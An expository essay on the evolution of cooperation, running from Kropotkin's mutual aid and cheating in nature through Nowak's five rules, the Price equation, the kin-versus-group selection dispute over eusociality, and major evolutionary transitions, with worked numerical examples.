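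Kropotkin rejected the idea that animals help each other out of love. A man who runs with a pail of water to a burning house may not know his neighbour, and Kropotkin thought that he acts on a wider instinct of solidarity, as horses do when they form a ring against wolves. Many animals also seem to enjoy company for its own sake. Hares live apart but meet to play, and cranes feed for a few hours in the morning and spend much of the rest of the day dancing and tossing pebbles. If Kropotkin was right, company is a narrow final goal, like sweet food, that happens to help animals survive. But a bird will stay with the flock whether it wants company or only safety, and Kropotkin admitted that it was extremely difficult to say whether pleasure or the need for protection brings animals together.

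### Why Russian naturalists read Darwin differently

In *Kropotkin Was No Crackpot*, the palaeontologist Gould (1988) wrote that he had long thought of Kropotkin as a well-meaning eccentric, until he read an article by the historian Daniel Todes. Todes had found that Kropotkin's objections to Darwin were standard among Russian naturalists. In 1880 the zoologist Karl Kessler told a congress of Russian naturalists that mutual aid mattered more than mutual struggle for the progress of species, and most of the zoologists present agreed.

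Todes gave political and geographical reasons. Russian radicals considered Malthus an apologist for capitalism, while conservatives thought his ideas typically British. The naturalist Nikolai Danilevsky traced Darwin's theory to English philosophy and economics, and remarked that English children box one against one whereas Russians prefer to fight in groups. Russia was also enormous and thinly populated, so it was hard to see people or animals there as running out of room. Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently, had both done their early fieldwork in the tropics, where many species live close together. Darwin compared nature to a surface packed with ten thousand wedges, where a new one can enter only by forcing another out.

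The British zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards, who also worked in the Arctic, later developed another theory that emphasized social groups. *"Mutual Aid" and "Animal Dispersion"*, a review article on the two men, gives their experience in the field as the main reason they departed from Darwin's emphasis on individual organisms. Still, geography can't be the whole explanation, because Kropotkin said he had seen little competition even where animals were plentiful, on lakes where millions of birds came to breed.

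Gould thought Kropotkin's basic argument was correct, since helping other members of its species is sometimes the best way for an animal to help itself. He thought Kropotkin may have overstated mutual aid, but that most Darwinians in Western Europe had overstated competition just as badly. Still, Gould was suspicious of any theory that attributes to nature the qualities its author wants in society, and Kropotkin wanted small communities that could manage without a central government.

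### Cheats inside the group

Kropotkin knew that some animals take without giving. Ants store liquid food in a crop and bring some of it up for hungry nestmates. Citing the Swiss entomologist Auguste Forel, he reported that ants treat a nestmate who refuses to share as an enemy, and that if she refuses during a battle, they attack her more fiercely than the real enemy. He also reported that a flock of sparrows intervenes when a lazy sparrow steals straw from another's nest. Punishment like this could remove the advantage of cheating. But punishing takes effort, which an ant or sparrow can save by leaving it to the others.

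Kropotkin's account of bees shows the gap in his theory most clearly. Some bees rob other hives instead of gathering food, and he noted that they become more common both when food is scarce and when it is unusually plentiful, as it is near sugar refineries. He claimed that natural selection must keep eliminating the robbers because solidarity is better for the species in the long run. This doesn't follow, because cheats can spread among helpers even though everyone ends up worse off, as in the donation game.

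Darwin described natural selection as working through advantages to individual organisms, but Kropotkin sometimes wrote as if it worked for whole species. Gould also criticized this mistake, though he added that Kropotkin more often appealed to individual benefit. Individual benefit explains why horses stay together in a snowstorm, since those that scatter tend to die, but not why a small bird would risk its life to drive off an eagle when it could leave the job to others.

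In *The Prince of Evolution*, a Scientific American interview, the biologist Lee Dugatkin says that Kropotkin did worry about cheating in human societies. Kropotkin believed that people had repeatedly formed successful cooperative groups, such as the medieval guilds, only for each to attract parasites who eventually brought it down. He looked for rules that would prevent this, but Dugatkin doubts that any of them fully satisfied him. Biologists largely stopped reading Kropotkin in the 1960s, when they began to study more rigorously how an animal that gives something up to help others can leave more offspring. Mathematicians have since worked out when helping can survive. In general, helpers must receive more of the benefit than cheats do.

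Cheats exist in nature as well as in theory. The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives in soil as separate amoebae, but when food runs out, tens of thousands of them gather into a single body. About a fifth die to form a stalk, which holds up the others while they turn into spores. In 2000 Joan Strassmann, Yong Zhu and David Queller mixed genetically different wild strains. In half of the mixtures, one strain contributed less than its share to the stalk and so gained more than its share of the spores. Kropotkin correctly predicted that students of pond life would find mutual support among microorganisms, but researchers have found cheating among them too.

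Cancer is a similar failure of cooperation inside a body, because cells that ignore the normal limits on division multiply and harm the rest. These cells usually die with the patient, but cheats can outlive the group that produced them if they can move to another. One example is a tumour that dogs pass to one another during mating. In 2019, Adrian Baez-Ortega and colleagues compared samples from 546 of these tumours and estimated that they all descend from the cells of one dog that lived between 4,000 and 8,500 years ago.

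### Cooperation against outsiders

Kropotkin's examples include a good deal of cooperative theft and violence. Kites band together to rob eagles, and wolves surround a cow on a mountainside and frighten it over the edge. The sparrows of the Luxembourg Gardens in Paris shared food among themselves and fought off any stranger that tried to join them. When Forel emptied a bag of ants into a meadow, they took over the crickets' holes and even wasps' nests. Kropotkin admired the strength these animals gained by acting together, but he conceded that the social instincts of ants and bees hardly extend beyond the nest.

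As groups grow larger, they can become more dangerous to outsiders even as their members fight less among themselves. Argentine ants from different nests often fight in South America, but across much of California they tolerate one another. In 1998 David Holway, Andrew Suarez and Ted Case reported that pairs of laboratory colonies that tolerated each other gathered more food and grew larger than pairs that fought. Tolerance between nests in California has helped the species displace native ants over large areas. The tolerant nests form vast colonies, and where two of these colonies meet, their workers kill each other along the border.

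Chimpanzees are the best-documented case among mammals. John Mitani, David Watts and Sylvia Amsler studied a large community at Ngogo in Uganda, whose males patrol the edges of their territory together. Between 1999 and 2008 the researchers saw or inferred 21 killings of chimpanzees from other communities, 13 of them probably from a single neighbouring group. In 2009 the Ngogo chimpanzees began to use much of the land where those 13 had died, and their territory grew by 22%.

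A later study by Brian Wood and colleagues compared the three years before this expansion with the three years after it. Births at Ngogo rose from 15 to 37, and an infant's chance of dying before age three fell from 41% to 8%. The males had taken risks together, and their community raised more young on land where their neighbours had lived. But Ngogo was an unusually large community, and this was a single expansion, so we can't infer from these figures how often such violence benefits a community.

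## Mathematical theory: five conditions under which cooperation spreads

In the basic donation game, selection removes cooperators from any large, well-mixed population. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) described five mechanisms that can prevent this and gave, for each, an inequality that must hold before selection can favour cooperators. Biologists already knew the mechanisms, some for decades, but Nowak wrote all five conditions in terms of the same two numbers, b and c.

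### Kin selection

Relatives share genes, so a gene that makes an animal help its relatives often benefits copies of itself. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out how close the relationship has to be. Relatedness, r, is the probability that two individuals share a gene by descent, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping if r > c/b, where c is the helper's loss and b is the relative's gain. With b = 3 and c = 1 the threshold is 1/3, so helping siblings spreads and helping cousins does not. A cousin would have to gain more than 8 for every 1 that the helper loses. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which the expected copies of a gene saved equal the copies lost.

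One way to derive the rule is to change who meets whom. Suppose that each individual spends a fraction r of its meetings with relatives who behave as it does, and the rest with random members of the population. If x is the share of cooperators, the average payoffs are:

cooperators: r(b − c) + (1 − r)(bx − c)

defectors: (1 − r)bx

Subtracting the second from the first leaves rb − c, which is 0.5 for siblings and −0.625 for cousins. The difference doesn't depend on x, so helping siblings spreads even when helpers are very rare. Helpers go from 1% of the population to 99% in a little over 18 units of time, about twice as long as defectors take to do the same in a well-mixed population. Nowak adds that the exact genetics of animals with two parents are more complicated to calculate.

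### Direct reciprocity

Helping someone unrelated can also leave the helper better off if the two will meet again. Let w be the probability that another round follows the current one. The average number of rounds is then 1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w), which is ten when w = 0.9.

Nowak compares two strategies. One always defects. The other is Tit for Tat, famous from computer tournaments in the early 1980s, which cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did in the previous one. Over all their rounds together, the players earn the following:

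- Two Tit for Tat players help each other every time and earn (b − c)/(1 − w) each.
- A Tit for Tat player who meets a defector helps once and then stops, so the first ends up with −c and the second with b.
- Two defectors earn 0.

Once nearly everyone plays Tit for Tat, a rare defector does worse than the others if

(b − c)/(1 − w) > b

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w, which is positive, gives

b − c > b − bw

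Taking b from both sides and changing the signs gives bw > c, or

w > c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, w must be above 1/3, which means an average of more than 1.5 rounds. At exactly 1/3, two Tit for Tat players earn 2 ÷ (2/3) = 3 each, the same as the defector. At w = 0.5, they earn 4 each.

This condition protects Tit for Tat once it is common, but doesn't explain how it spreads when rare. A lone Tit for Tat player among defectors earns −1 while they earn 0, so always defecting is stable for any w below 1. Tit for Tat does better than defection only when its share of the population exceeds c(1 − w)/(w(b − c)), or (1 − w)/(2w) in this example.

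| Chance of another round (w) | Average number of rounds | Share that Tit for Tat must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% |

The required share becomes small but never reaches zero. Kinship could help Tit for Tat spread from below that share. At w = 0.9, a Tit for Tat player gains 20 from meeting its own type and loses 1 by meeting a defector, so a few of them can spread if more than one in 21 of their meetings is with their own type. In a small population, Tit for Tat can also spread by luck. When the game has only a slight effect on fitness, a single Tit for Tat player's descendants are more likely to take over than those of a player whose strategy makes no difference to fitness, if the required share is below one third. Here that requires w > 0.6, which is stricter than w > 1/3.

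Tit for Tat also isn't evolutionarily stable in the full sense. The derivation considers only one kind of newcomer, and selection doesn't keep out players who always cooperate, because among Tit for Tat players they earn exactly as much as everyone else. If enough of them accumulate by chance, defectors can exploit them in every round. Nowak notes that models with occasional mistakes often cycle from defection to Tit for Tat to unconditional cooperation and back to defection.

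### The folk theorem

Repeated games have many stable outcomes besides mutual help. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem because they knew it long before anyone published a proof. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin published a general version in 1986. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Roughly, if another round is likely enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more on average than it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the donation game, a player can always guarantee itself at least 0 by never helping, so any feasible pattern that gives both players more than 0 on average can be an equilibrium.

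Suppose that Ann helps Ben in every round, while Ben helps Ann only in every second round. Ann averages 0.5 a round and Ben 2.5. Each will stop helping forever if the other departs from this pattern. Ann is most tempted to depart when Ben is about to help her, because she could take 3 and give nothing. But at w = 0.9, continuing is worth about 5.8 to her, including the current round, so she keeps helping. The arrangement holds whenever w is above about 0.77. At w = 0.9, equal cooperation and never helping are also equilibria.

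The theorem therefore shows that self-interested players can sustain cooperation, but it gives no reason to expect that they will, or that their cooperation will be fair. *Transforming the Dilemma* (Taylor and Nowak, 2007) connects the theorem with the condition on w, which the paper calls a minimum requirement for cooperation to evolve.

The argument also works for agents with very different final goals. Ann might want stamps and Ben might value his own survival, but both would have reason to keep to the arrangement if payoffs bring them more of what they want. They must also be patient. A player who values a payoff in the next round at only 60% of the same payoff now should replace w with 0.6w. At w = 0.5, 0.6w is 0.3, which is below 1/3, so this player would do better to defect against Tit for Tat.

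### Indirect reciprocity

People often help strangers they will never meet again, and a reputation for helping can bring help from others. Let q be the probability that a player knows the reputation of the person in front of them. Cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors. When nearly everyone cooperates, a cooperator earns b − c, and a rare defector gets help only from those who don't recognize it, so it earns b(1 − q). Cooperators do better if

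b − c > b(1 − q), which gives q > c/b

In the example, the threshold is again 1/3. If players know each other's reputations half the time, cooperators earn 2 and the defector earns 1.5. If they know reputations only one time in five, the defector earns 2.4.

Apart from a common factor, these payoffs are the same as in the repeated game, with q in place of w. *Correction to 'Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes'* (Ito and Tanimoto, 2020) concludes that the five rules contain only four different ways of relaxing the dilemma. As in the repeated game, cooperation through reputation is also hard to start, because a lone cooperator among defectors still loses by helping those it doesn't recognize.

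The inequality leaves out how players earn their reputations. If everyone who refuses to help gets a bad reputation, a cooperator who turns away a known defector will look like a defector too. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, studied a norm that avoids this problem. A player earns a good reputation by helping someone with a good reputation or refusing someone with a bad one, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. In their model, which included selection between groups, natural selection and mutation led to this norm. In real life, opinions also come in degrees, and two people may disagree about a third. According to Nowak, nobody had managed an exact analysis of that case as of 2006.

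### Networks

Animals and people deal mostly with those around them. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) models a network in which every individual has k neighbours. A cooperator loses c in fitness for each neighbour, and each neighbour gains b. At each step a random individual dies and a neighbour's offspring takes its place, with each neighbour's chance proportional to its fitness. Selection then favours cooperators if b/c > k. If b/c = 3, for example, it favours them on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not on a square grid, where everyone has four.

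The ring case can be checked by hand. Suppose that a block of cooperators borders a block of defectors, and the defector at the border dies. The cooperator on one side of the gap received 3 from the cooperator behind it and lost 1 for each of its two neighbours, so it earned 1. The defector on the other side had only defectors for neighbours and earned 0. If the cooperator at the border dies instead, the next cooperator earned 6 − 2 = 4 and the defector across the gap earned 3. In both cases the cooperator earned 1 more than the defector, so the block of cooperators tends to grow.

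The result changes if birth comes before death. An individual reproduces with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. The border moves only when one of the two individuals next to it reproduces across it. Both have one cooperating neighbour, so the cooperator earns 3 − 2 = 1 and the defector earns 3. Raising b wouldn't help cooperation, because both would gain equally. In *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) found that selection never favours cooperation under this procedure when everyone has the same number of neighbours, however the cooperators are arranged at the start.

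Models of imitation are just as sensitive. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that b/c must exceed k + 2 if individuals sometimes keep their own strategy and otherwise copy a neighbour, favouring fitter ones. On a ring, where k = 2, the ratio must exceed 4, so cooperation fails with b = 3 and c = 1. *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006) showed that if individuals compare themselves with just one neighbour at a time, the outcome is the same as when birth comes first.

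The order of birth and death matters because it determines who competes with whom. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* compares four procedures, which differ in whether payoffs affect births or deaths and whether that event comes first or second. Network structure can help cooperators when payoffs affect the second event, where only neighbours compete, but has no effect when they affect the first. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, called this sensitivity to order troubling because births and deaths in nature don't take strict turns.

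The network rule also assumes weak selection, meaning that the game has only a small effect on fitness. In the simulations by Ohtsuki and colleagues, a payoff of 3 raised fitness from 0.99 to 1.02. This assumption is reasonable if many other things affect how fast individuals multiply, but less so if success in the game largely decides who survives. Selection "favours" cooperation if the descendants of a lone cooperator are more likely to take over than those of an individual whose behaviour has no effect on fitness. In a population of 500, the cooperator's chance only has to exceed 1 in 500, so its line will usually die out even when selection favours it.

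For networks where some individuals have more neighbours than others, the simulations suggested using the average number. This works less well when the numbers vary widely, as on a star, where one central individual is linked to all the others and they have no other links. The average number of neighbours on a star is just under two, which suggests that cooperation should spread when b/c = 3. But Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, report that cooperators do no better on a star than in a large well-mixed population, so selection doesn't favour them however large the benefit is.

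### Group selection

Defectors multiply faster than cooperators within a mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow faster than groups of defectors. *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2006) models both effects. The population consists of m groups with at most n members each. Individuals play the game within their own group, and their offspring join the same group. Occasionally a full group splits in two and another group, picked at random, dies out, which keeps the number of groups at m. Selection favours cooperators if b/c > 1 + n/m. With b/c = 3, n must be less than 2m, so a population with groups of up to ten members needs at least six groups.

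To take over the population, the descendants of a single cooperator first have to displace the defectors in their own group, where their disadvantage increases with the size of the group. Their group then has to displace all the others, and its advantage increases with the number of groups. Many small groups are therefore better for cooperation than a few large ones.

The rule is an approximation for many groups that seldom split, again under weak selection. A more precise version, b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2), raises the minimum in the example from six groups to eight. Migration makes the condition harder to meet, because it adds the average number of migrants a group receives during its lifetime to the right-hand side. With ten groups of ten, each group must receive fewer than one migrant on average over its lifetime.

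*The cancellation effect at the group level* identifies another assumption of this model and others in the field: every group competes equally with every other. If groups compete mainly with their neighbours, and cooperative groups tend to live next to one another, the cooperative groups could lose much of their advantage.

Cooperators in this model spread at the expense of outsiders. Whenever their group splits, another group dies, and individuals help only members of their own group. The model is much closer to the Ngogo chimpanzees than to Kropotkin's man with a pail of water.

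### Assortment as the common factor

In all five models, cooperators have to receive help more often than defectors do, and the difference has to exceed c/b. Under kin selection, a defector receives help in a share (1 − r)x of its meetings and a cooperator in a share r + (1 − r)x, so the difference is r. When nearly everyone plays Tit for Tat, a Tit for Tat player receives help in every round. A defector receives it only in the first, which is a share 1 − w of the average number of rounds, so the difference is w. On a network where each death comes before the birth that replaces it, a cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour out of k than the defector it competes with, so the difference is 1/k. Nowak points out that the group model has the same form as the kin model if m/(m + n) replaces relatedness.

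| Mechanism | Extra help that cooperators receive | Example above 1/3 | Example below 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kin selection** | r | Siblings: 0.5 | Cousins: 0.125 |
| **Direct reciprocity** | w | Two rounds on average: 0.5 | 1.25 rounds on average: 0.2 |
| **Indirect reciprocity** | q | Reputation known half the time: 0.5 | Reputation known one time in five: 0.2 |
| **Networks** | 1/k | Ring: 0.5 | Square grid: 0.25 |
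| **Group selection** | m/(m + n) | Ten groups of ten: 0.5 | Four groups of ten: 0.29 |

Each condition can fail, so none of the rules implies that cooperation wins in general. For example, a population of cousins who meet once, don't know each other's reputations and mix freely would lose its cooperators. Meeting one condition doesn't make cooperation inevitable either, because a population of defectors remains stable under both direct and indirect reciprocity.

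In *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, Fletcher and Doebeli (2008) argued that the basic explanation for altruism is assortment, meaning that helpers receive more help than others do, and that rival theories are mostly different ways of counting its effects. They used a game in which each cooperator pays c to add b to a pot that the whole group shares equally. In a group of four with b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator gets back 0.75 from its own contribution, a net loss of 0.25. Cooperators do better than defectors only if the average number of cooperators among their three partners exceeds the average among defectors' partners by more than 1/3. If groups form at random, both types have equally cooperative partners on average, so cooperators do worse.

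Fletcher and Doebeli don't think that helpers need to be related, and a thought experiment shows why. Suppose that either of two genes, A or B, causes a bacterium to release a useful enzyme at some loss of fitness to itself. An experimenter always pairs carriers of A with carriers of B, and pairs defectors, which have neither gene, with one another. Both genes spread, although neither ever helps a copy of itself. The same reasoning applies to cooperation between species, where partners may be very different genetically. It also explains why Tit for Tat succeeds, since the strategy creates assortment by returning help to those who give it.

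Taylor and Nowak had already responded to this kind of criticism in 2007. They agreed that all five mechanisms involve assortment, but called it "the consequence of a mechanism" and said the important question is how a population achieves it. They gave the same answer to biologists who treat group selection as a form of kin selection because one method of calculation covers both. In their view, a method of calculation doesn't cause anything. Animals could recognize their kin in a population without groups, and human groups could compete through their customs even if their members weren't related.

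The two sides are closer than they first appear, since Fletcher and Doebeli also say that the real problem is to find out what produces assortment in nature. Their account better explains why a mechanism works, and it covers cases that Nowak's five leave out. Nowak's list is more useful for predicting whether cooperation will survive in a particular population, because researchers can try to measure how often its members meet again or how many neighbours they have, whereas the amount of assortment is usually what they are trying to work out.

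The list may not be complete. Taylor and Nowak mention models in which individuals can decline to play, which lets some cooperation survive even in a well-mixed population. They don't count punishment as a separate mechanism, because it adds a third action to the game and because the models that use it depend on direct or indirect reciprocity. When ants attack a nestmate for refusing to share food, something such as kinship with the nestmates who gain still has to make up for what each attacker loses.

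## Group selection and the dispute over the Wilsons' theory

In the first half of the twentieth century, biologists often assumed, as Kropotkin sometimes did, that natural selection favours whatever is good for the species. *Price's equation made clear* describes how they gradually recognized that an individual's interests can conflict with those of its group. By the end of the 1960s, most had rejected group selection as an explanation for altruism.

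David Sloan Wilson and Edward O. Wilson, two unrelated American biologists, thought their colleagues had gone too far in rejecting group selection. David Sloan Wilson had defended it since the 1970s. Edward O. Wilson was a leading authority on ants and the best-known founder of sociobiology, the study of the biological basis of social behaviour. In *Rethinking the theoretical foundation of sociobiology* (2007), they argued that sociobiology was in disarray partly because it had never properly reconsidered that rejection. Their own theory rests on two claims: selfish individuals do better than altruists within a group, and groups of altruists do better than selfish groups. Here, an altruist is any individual that cooperates, whatever its motives.

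### The Price equation

Whether altruism spreads depends on which of the two effects is larger. George Price, who also helped develop the idea of evolutionary stability, published an equation in 1970 that can measure both.

Suppose that a population consists of groups of equal size. For each group, let p be the share of altruists, w the average number of offspring per member, and Δp the difference between the altruists' share among the offspring and their share among the parents. E stands for an average over all the groups, and w̄ and p̄ are the averages of w and p. Groups with a higher w contribute more offspring, so the altruists' share of the whole next generation is E(w(p + Δp))/w̄. Subtracting p̄ gives the change in the whole population, Δp̄, and multiplying by w̄ gives

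w̄ × Δp̄ = E(wp) − w̄p̄ + E(w × Δp)

The first two terms on the right are the covariance of w and p, which is positive if groups with more altruists tend to have more offspring. The equation then becomes

w̄ × Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(w × Δp)

*The Price Equation Program* interprets the covariance as the change due to selection between groups and the last term as the change due to selection between individuals within groups. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* treats the covariance as the formal definition of group selection.

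### A worked example with two groups

Suppose there are two groups of 100, one with 80 altruists and the other with 20. Everyone has a baseline of 10 offspring. Altruists have 1 fewer, and every member of a group has extra offspring equal to 3 times the group's share of altruists. Offspring behave like their parents.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 80 | 20 |
| Offspring per altruist | 11.4 | 9.6 |
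| Offspring per selfish member | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| Altruists among the offspring | 912 | 192 |
| All offspring | 1,160 | 1,040 |
| Altruists' share of the offspring | 78.6% | 18.5% |

The altruists' share falls from 80% to 78.6% in group A and from 20% to 18.5% in the other group. But group A has more offspring, so the altruists' overall share rises slightly, from 50% of the parents to 50.2% of the offspring (1,104 of 2,200). Both of the Wilsons' claims therefore hold in this example.

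In the Price equation, the between-group term is 0.18 and the within-group term is −0.16. Dividing their sum, 0.02, by the average of 11 offspring gives an increase of 0.0018 in the altruists' overall share, or about 0.2 percentage points. The result depends on how different the groups are. If the groups had started with 75 and 25 altruists, the overall share would have fallen to 49.4%.

The increase also doesn't last if the groups stay apart. If the same rules apply every generation, the altruists' overall share peaks at 50.7% after five generations and is below 50% by the ninth. Group A makes up a growing share of the population, but selfish members are taking over inside it. Mixing everyone together and forming new groups at random wouldn't help, because both groups would then be close to half altruists. For altruism to keep spreading, something has to keep producing groups with different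 proportions of altruists.

Group selection can sustain self-sacrifice when founding groups are very small. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* applies the Price equation to organisms that die in the act of helping others. These organisms persisted only if the population was split into groups so small, with an average size below about 1.5, that most contained a single type. The calculation agreed with the paper's experiments.

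A breeder can also choose between groups directly. In an experiment published in 1996, William Muir selected whole cages of laying hens for breeding according to how well all the birds in each cage did. Selecting the best individual layers can favour hens that bully their cage mates. Between the second and fourth generations, yearly mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, and yearly egg production rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen. However, the hens in each cage had the same father, so kin selection could explain this result just as well as group selection.

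### Kin selection gives the same answer

In the two-group example, kin-selection accounting measures how much more altruism altruists receive than selfish individuals do. The average altruist lives in a group with 68% altruists, counting itself, and the average selfish individual lives in one with 32%. The difference, called the assortment, is 0.36, just above c/b = 1/3, so altruism should spread. Multiplying the assortment by the benefit of 3 gives 1.08, which exceeds the cost of 1 by 0.08. This matches the difference in average offspring, which is 11.04 for altruists and 10.96 for selfish individuals.

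Both methods describe the same births, so a biologist could use either one here. Their agreement also means that a positive between-group term isn't evidence that groups played any special role. Suppose a trait gave its bearers one extra offspring and had no effect on anyone else. With the same two groups, the Price equation would attribute 36% of the trait's spread to selection between groups, only because one group contained more bearers.

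The dispute is therefore mostly about causes and about which method is more useful. It became much more heated when Edward O. Wilson and two mathematicians claimed that kin-selection theory had failed in its best-known case.

### The 2010 paper on insect societies

In a eusocial species, some members give up part or all of their own reproduction to raise the offspring of others. Ants, termites, and some bees and wasps are eusocial. Darwin worried about how selection could produce sterile workers, and many biologists thought Hamilton had solved the problem with kin selection.

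The solution seemed to fit ants, bees and wasps especially well, because their males hatch from unfertilized eggs. A father has only one set of chromosomes and passes all of it to every daughter, so full sisters have a relatedness of 3/4, while a mother and daughter have a relatedness of 1/2. A female might spread more of her genes by raising sisters than by raising daughters. But her relatedness to her brothers is 1/4, so this advantage disappears if she raises equal numbers of sisters and brothers.

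Edward O. Wilson had been one of the theory's main supporters, but he told The New York Times (2010) that it "was getting tattered". Martin Nowak read about Wilson's doubts in a 2008 article and contacted him. Nowak, Wilson and Corina Tarnita then attacked the theory on biological and mathematical grounds.

Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010), in *The evolution of eusociality*, pointed out that termites, mole rats and some shrimps and beetles are eusocial without the unusual genetics of ants. About 70,000 known species of parasitic wasps and their relatives have those genetics, but none is eusocial. Close relatedness can even harm a colony, since honeybee colonies with more genetic variety resist disease better and keep their nests at a steadier temperature.

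Nowak and his coauthors argued that the main factor in the origin of eusociality was a nest that takes a lot of work to build, is easy to defend and is close to food. Every species they listed as having a simple form of eusociality builds and occupies such nests. Some solitary bees also divide up foraging, tunnelling and guarding when experimenters force them to live together, so a species might need only a small genetic change to become social. A colony then grows as the queen's offspring stay to help, which makes its members close relatives, so in this account relatedness is a consequence of eusociality rather than its cause.

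The mathematical objection concerned inclusive fitness, which Hamilton used to analyse kin selection. Inclusive fitness adds the effect of an individual's behaviour on its own reproduction to the effects on others' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness. According to Nowak and colleagues, this method requires weak selection, effects that add up pair by pair, and particular kinds of population structure. They saw no reason to use it, because wherever it works, it gives the same answer as ordinary calculations of natural selection. They also claimed that "Hamilton's rule almost never holds", because the quantity that has to exceed c/b usually isn't relatedness.

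### The critics' reply

Woodford (2019) recounts in *Evaluating inclusive fitness* that the 2010 paper drew several highly critical responses, including one that 137 biologists signed. That reply appeared in *Nature* in 2011 and claimed that inclusive fitness is as general as the genetic theory of natural selection. The signatories also thought the 2010 paper had ignored the successful predictions of inclusive fitness theory, for example about how many sons and daughters animals should produce.

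Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson replied that their critics had repeated the usual defence without addressing the new mathematical results. They accepted that relatedness matters, but treated it as one aspect of population structure, to be analysed with game theory or population genetics.

The critics' best biological evidence came from William Hughes and colleagues, who compared 267 species of ants, bees and wasps in 2008. In all eight lineages, eusociality seems to have begun in species whose females mated with only one male. Single mating makes a female as closely related to her siblings, on average, as to her own offspring. Its presence in every lineage would be hard to explain if relatedness were only a by-product. Still, single mating can't be sufficient, and the nest may explain why so few species with close relatives became eusocial.

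The argument resumed in 2015, when *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* varied relatedness in a model like that of the 2010 paper and concluded that it did matter. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, objected that this work misrepresented the 2010 paper and modelled hypothetical events with no bearing on how eusociality evolved. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, took Nowak and Allen's position to be that other factors decide which species become eusocial once relatedness is high and constant. They replied that this follows directly from Hamilton's rule, because only b and c can make a difference if r is fixed.

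### What b and c mean

Much of the mathematical disagreement comes from two ways of defining the benefit b and the cost c. If they are fixed payoffs, as in the donation game, Hamilton's rule often fails. But the rule's defenders often calculate b and c afterwards, by fitting a linear model to data that predicts each individual's number of offspring from its own genes and its partner's. With this definition, the rule correctly gives the direction of change in every case.

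Allen (2025) explains in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* that this success is less impressive than it sounds, because researchers can fit the line only if they already know how many offspring everyone had, and therefore whether the trait spread. The rule then adds no new prediction.

The fitted numbers can also be misleading. Suppose individuals meet at random, cooperating costs 1, and two cooperators who meet each gain an extra 2. If x is the share of cooperators, their average payoff minus that of defectors is 2x − 1, whatever the ordinary benefit of receiving help. A straight-line fit gives a "cost" of 0.8 when 10% of the population cooperates and −0.8 when 90% does. Hamilton's rule correctly implies that cooperation declines in the first case and spreads in the second, but the fitted cost becomes a gain even though the rules for payoffs are the same.

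van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, proposes a way out. Adding a separate term for working together keeps the cost at 1 and the extra gain at 2 in every generation. Further terms can describe other kinds of interaction, and each choice of terms produces its own version of Hamilton's rule. All these versions are equally true, so being true in general is no reason to prefer the original one. Researchers should use ordinary statistics to find the model that fits their data, and a good sign is that its supposed constants stay constant as the population changes. This gives both sides part of what they wanted, since the original rule is always correct but often describes the biology badly.

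Other biologists still disagree about what inclusive fitness should include. Lutz Fromhage and colleagues have proposed "folk inclusive fitness", which counts all of an individual's own offspring, including those it could raise only with others' help. Wild and West (2026) object in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* that this counts some offspring twice. Suppose a gene makes full siblings help each other, and helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the sibling's by 1.5. Hamilton's rule gives 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so the gene should decline. Folk inclusive fitness adds another 0.75 for the help the individual receives from siblings with the same gene, which wrongly makes the total positive.

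Fromhage and a coauthor had noticed the problem and suggested comparing the total with what it would have been if the individual had not helped. Wild and West reply that this correction only leads back to ordinary inclusive fitness, which they defend as a very useful approximation even where effects don't simply add together. The method rejected in the 2010 paper therefore remains in use, though its scope is still disputed.

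### Major transitions in evolution

Selection between groups has its greatest effect when members of the same group barely differ in the trait being selected. If group A in the worked example had contained only altruists and group B none, the within-group term would have been zero, and the altruists' share would have risen from 50% to 54.5% in one generation. Living things have come close to this condition several times, and animal bodies are one of the results.

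*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes these major transitions as events in which units that once reproduced independently became parts of a new individual. Genes joined into chromosomes, microbes merged into the complex cells of plants and animals, single cells evolved into multicellular organisms, and some insects formed eusocial societies. For a transition to occur, the parts must live together and also come to share a reproductive fate, so that a part can leave descendants only if the whole does.

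*The role of the ecological scaffold* distinguishes models of group selection in which a group's fitness depends on how many offspring its members have from models in which it depends on how well the group itself reproduces. The two groups of 100 are an example of the first kind. An animal's body is an example of the second, because its fitness depends on how many new animals it produces, not how many cells it contains.

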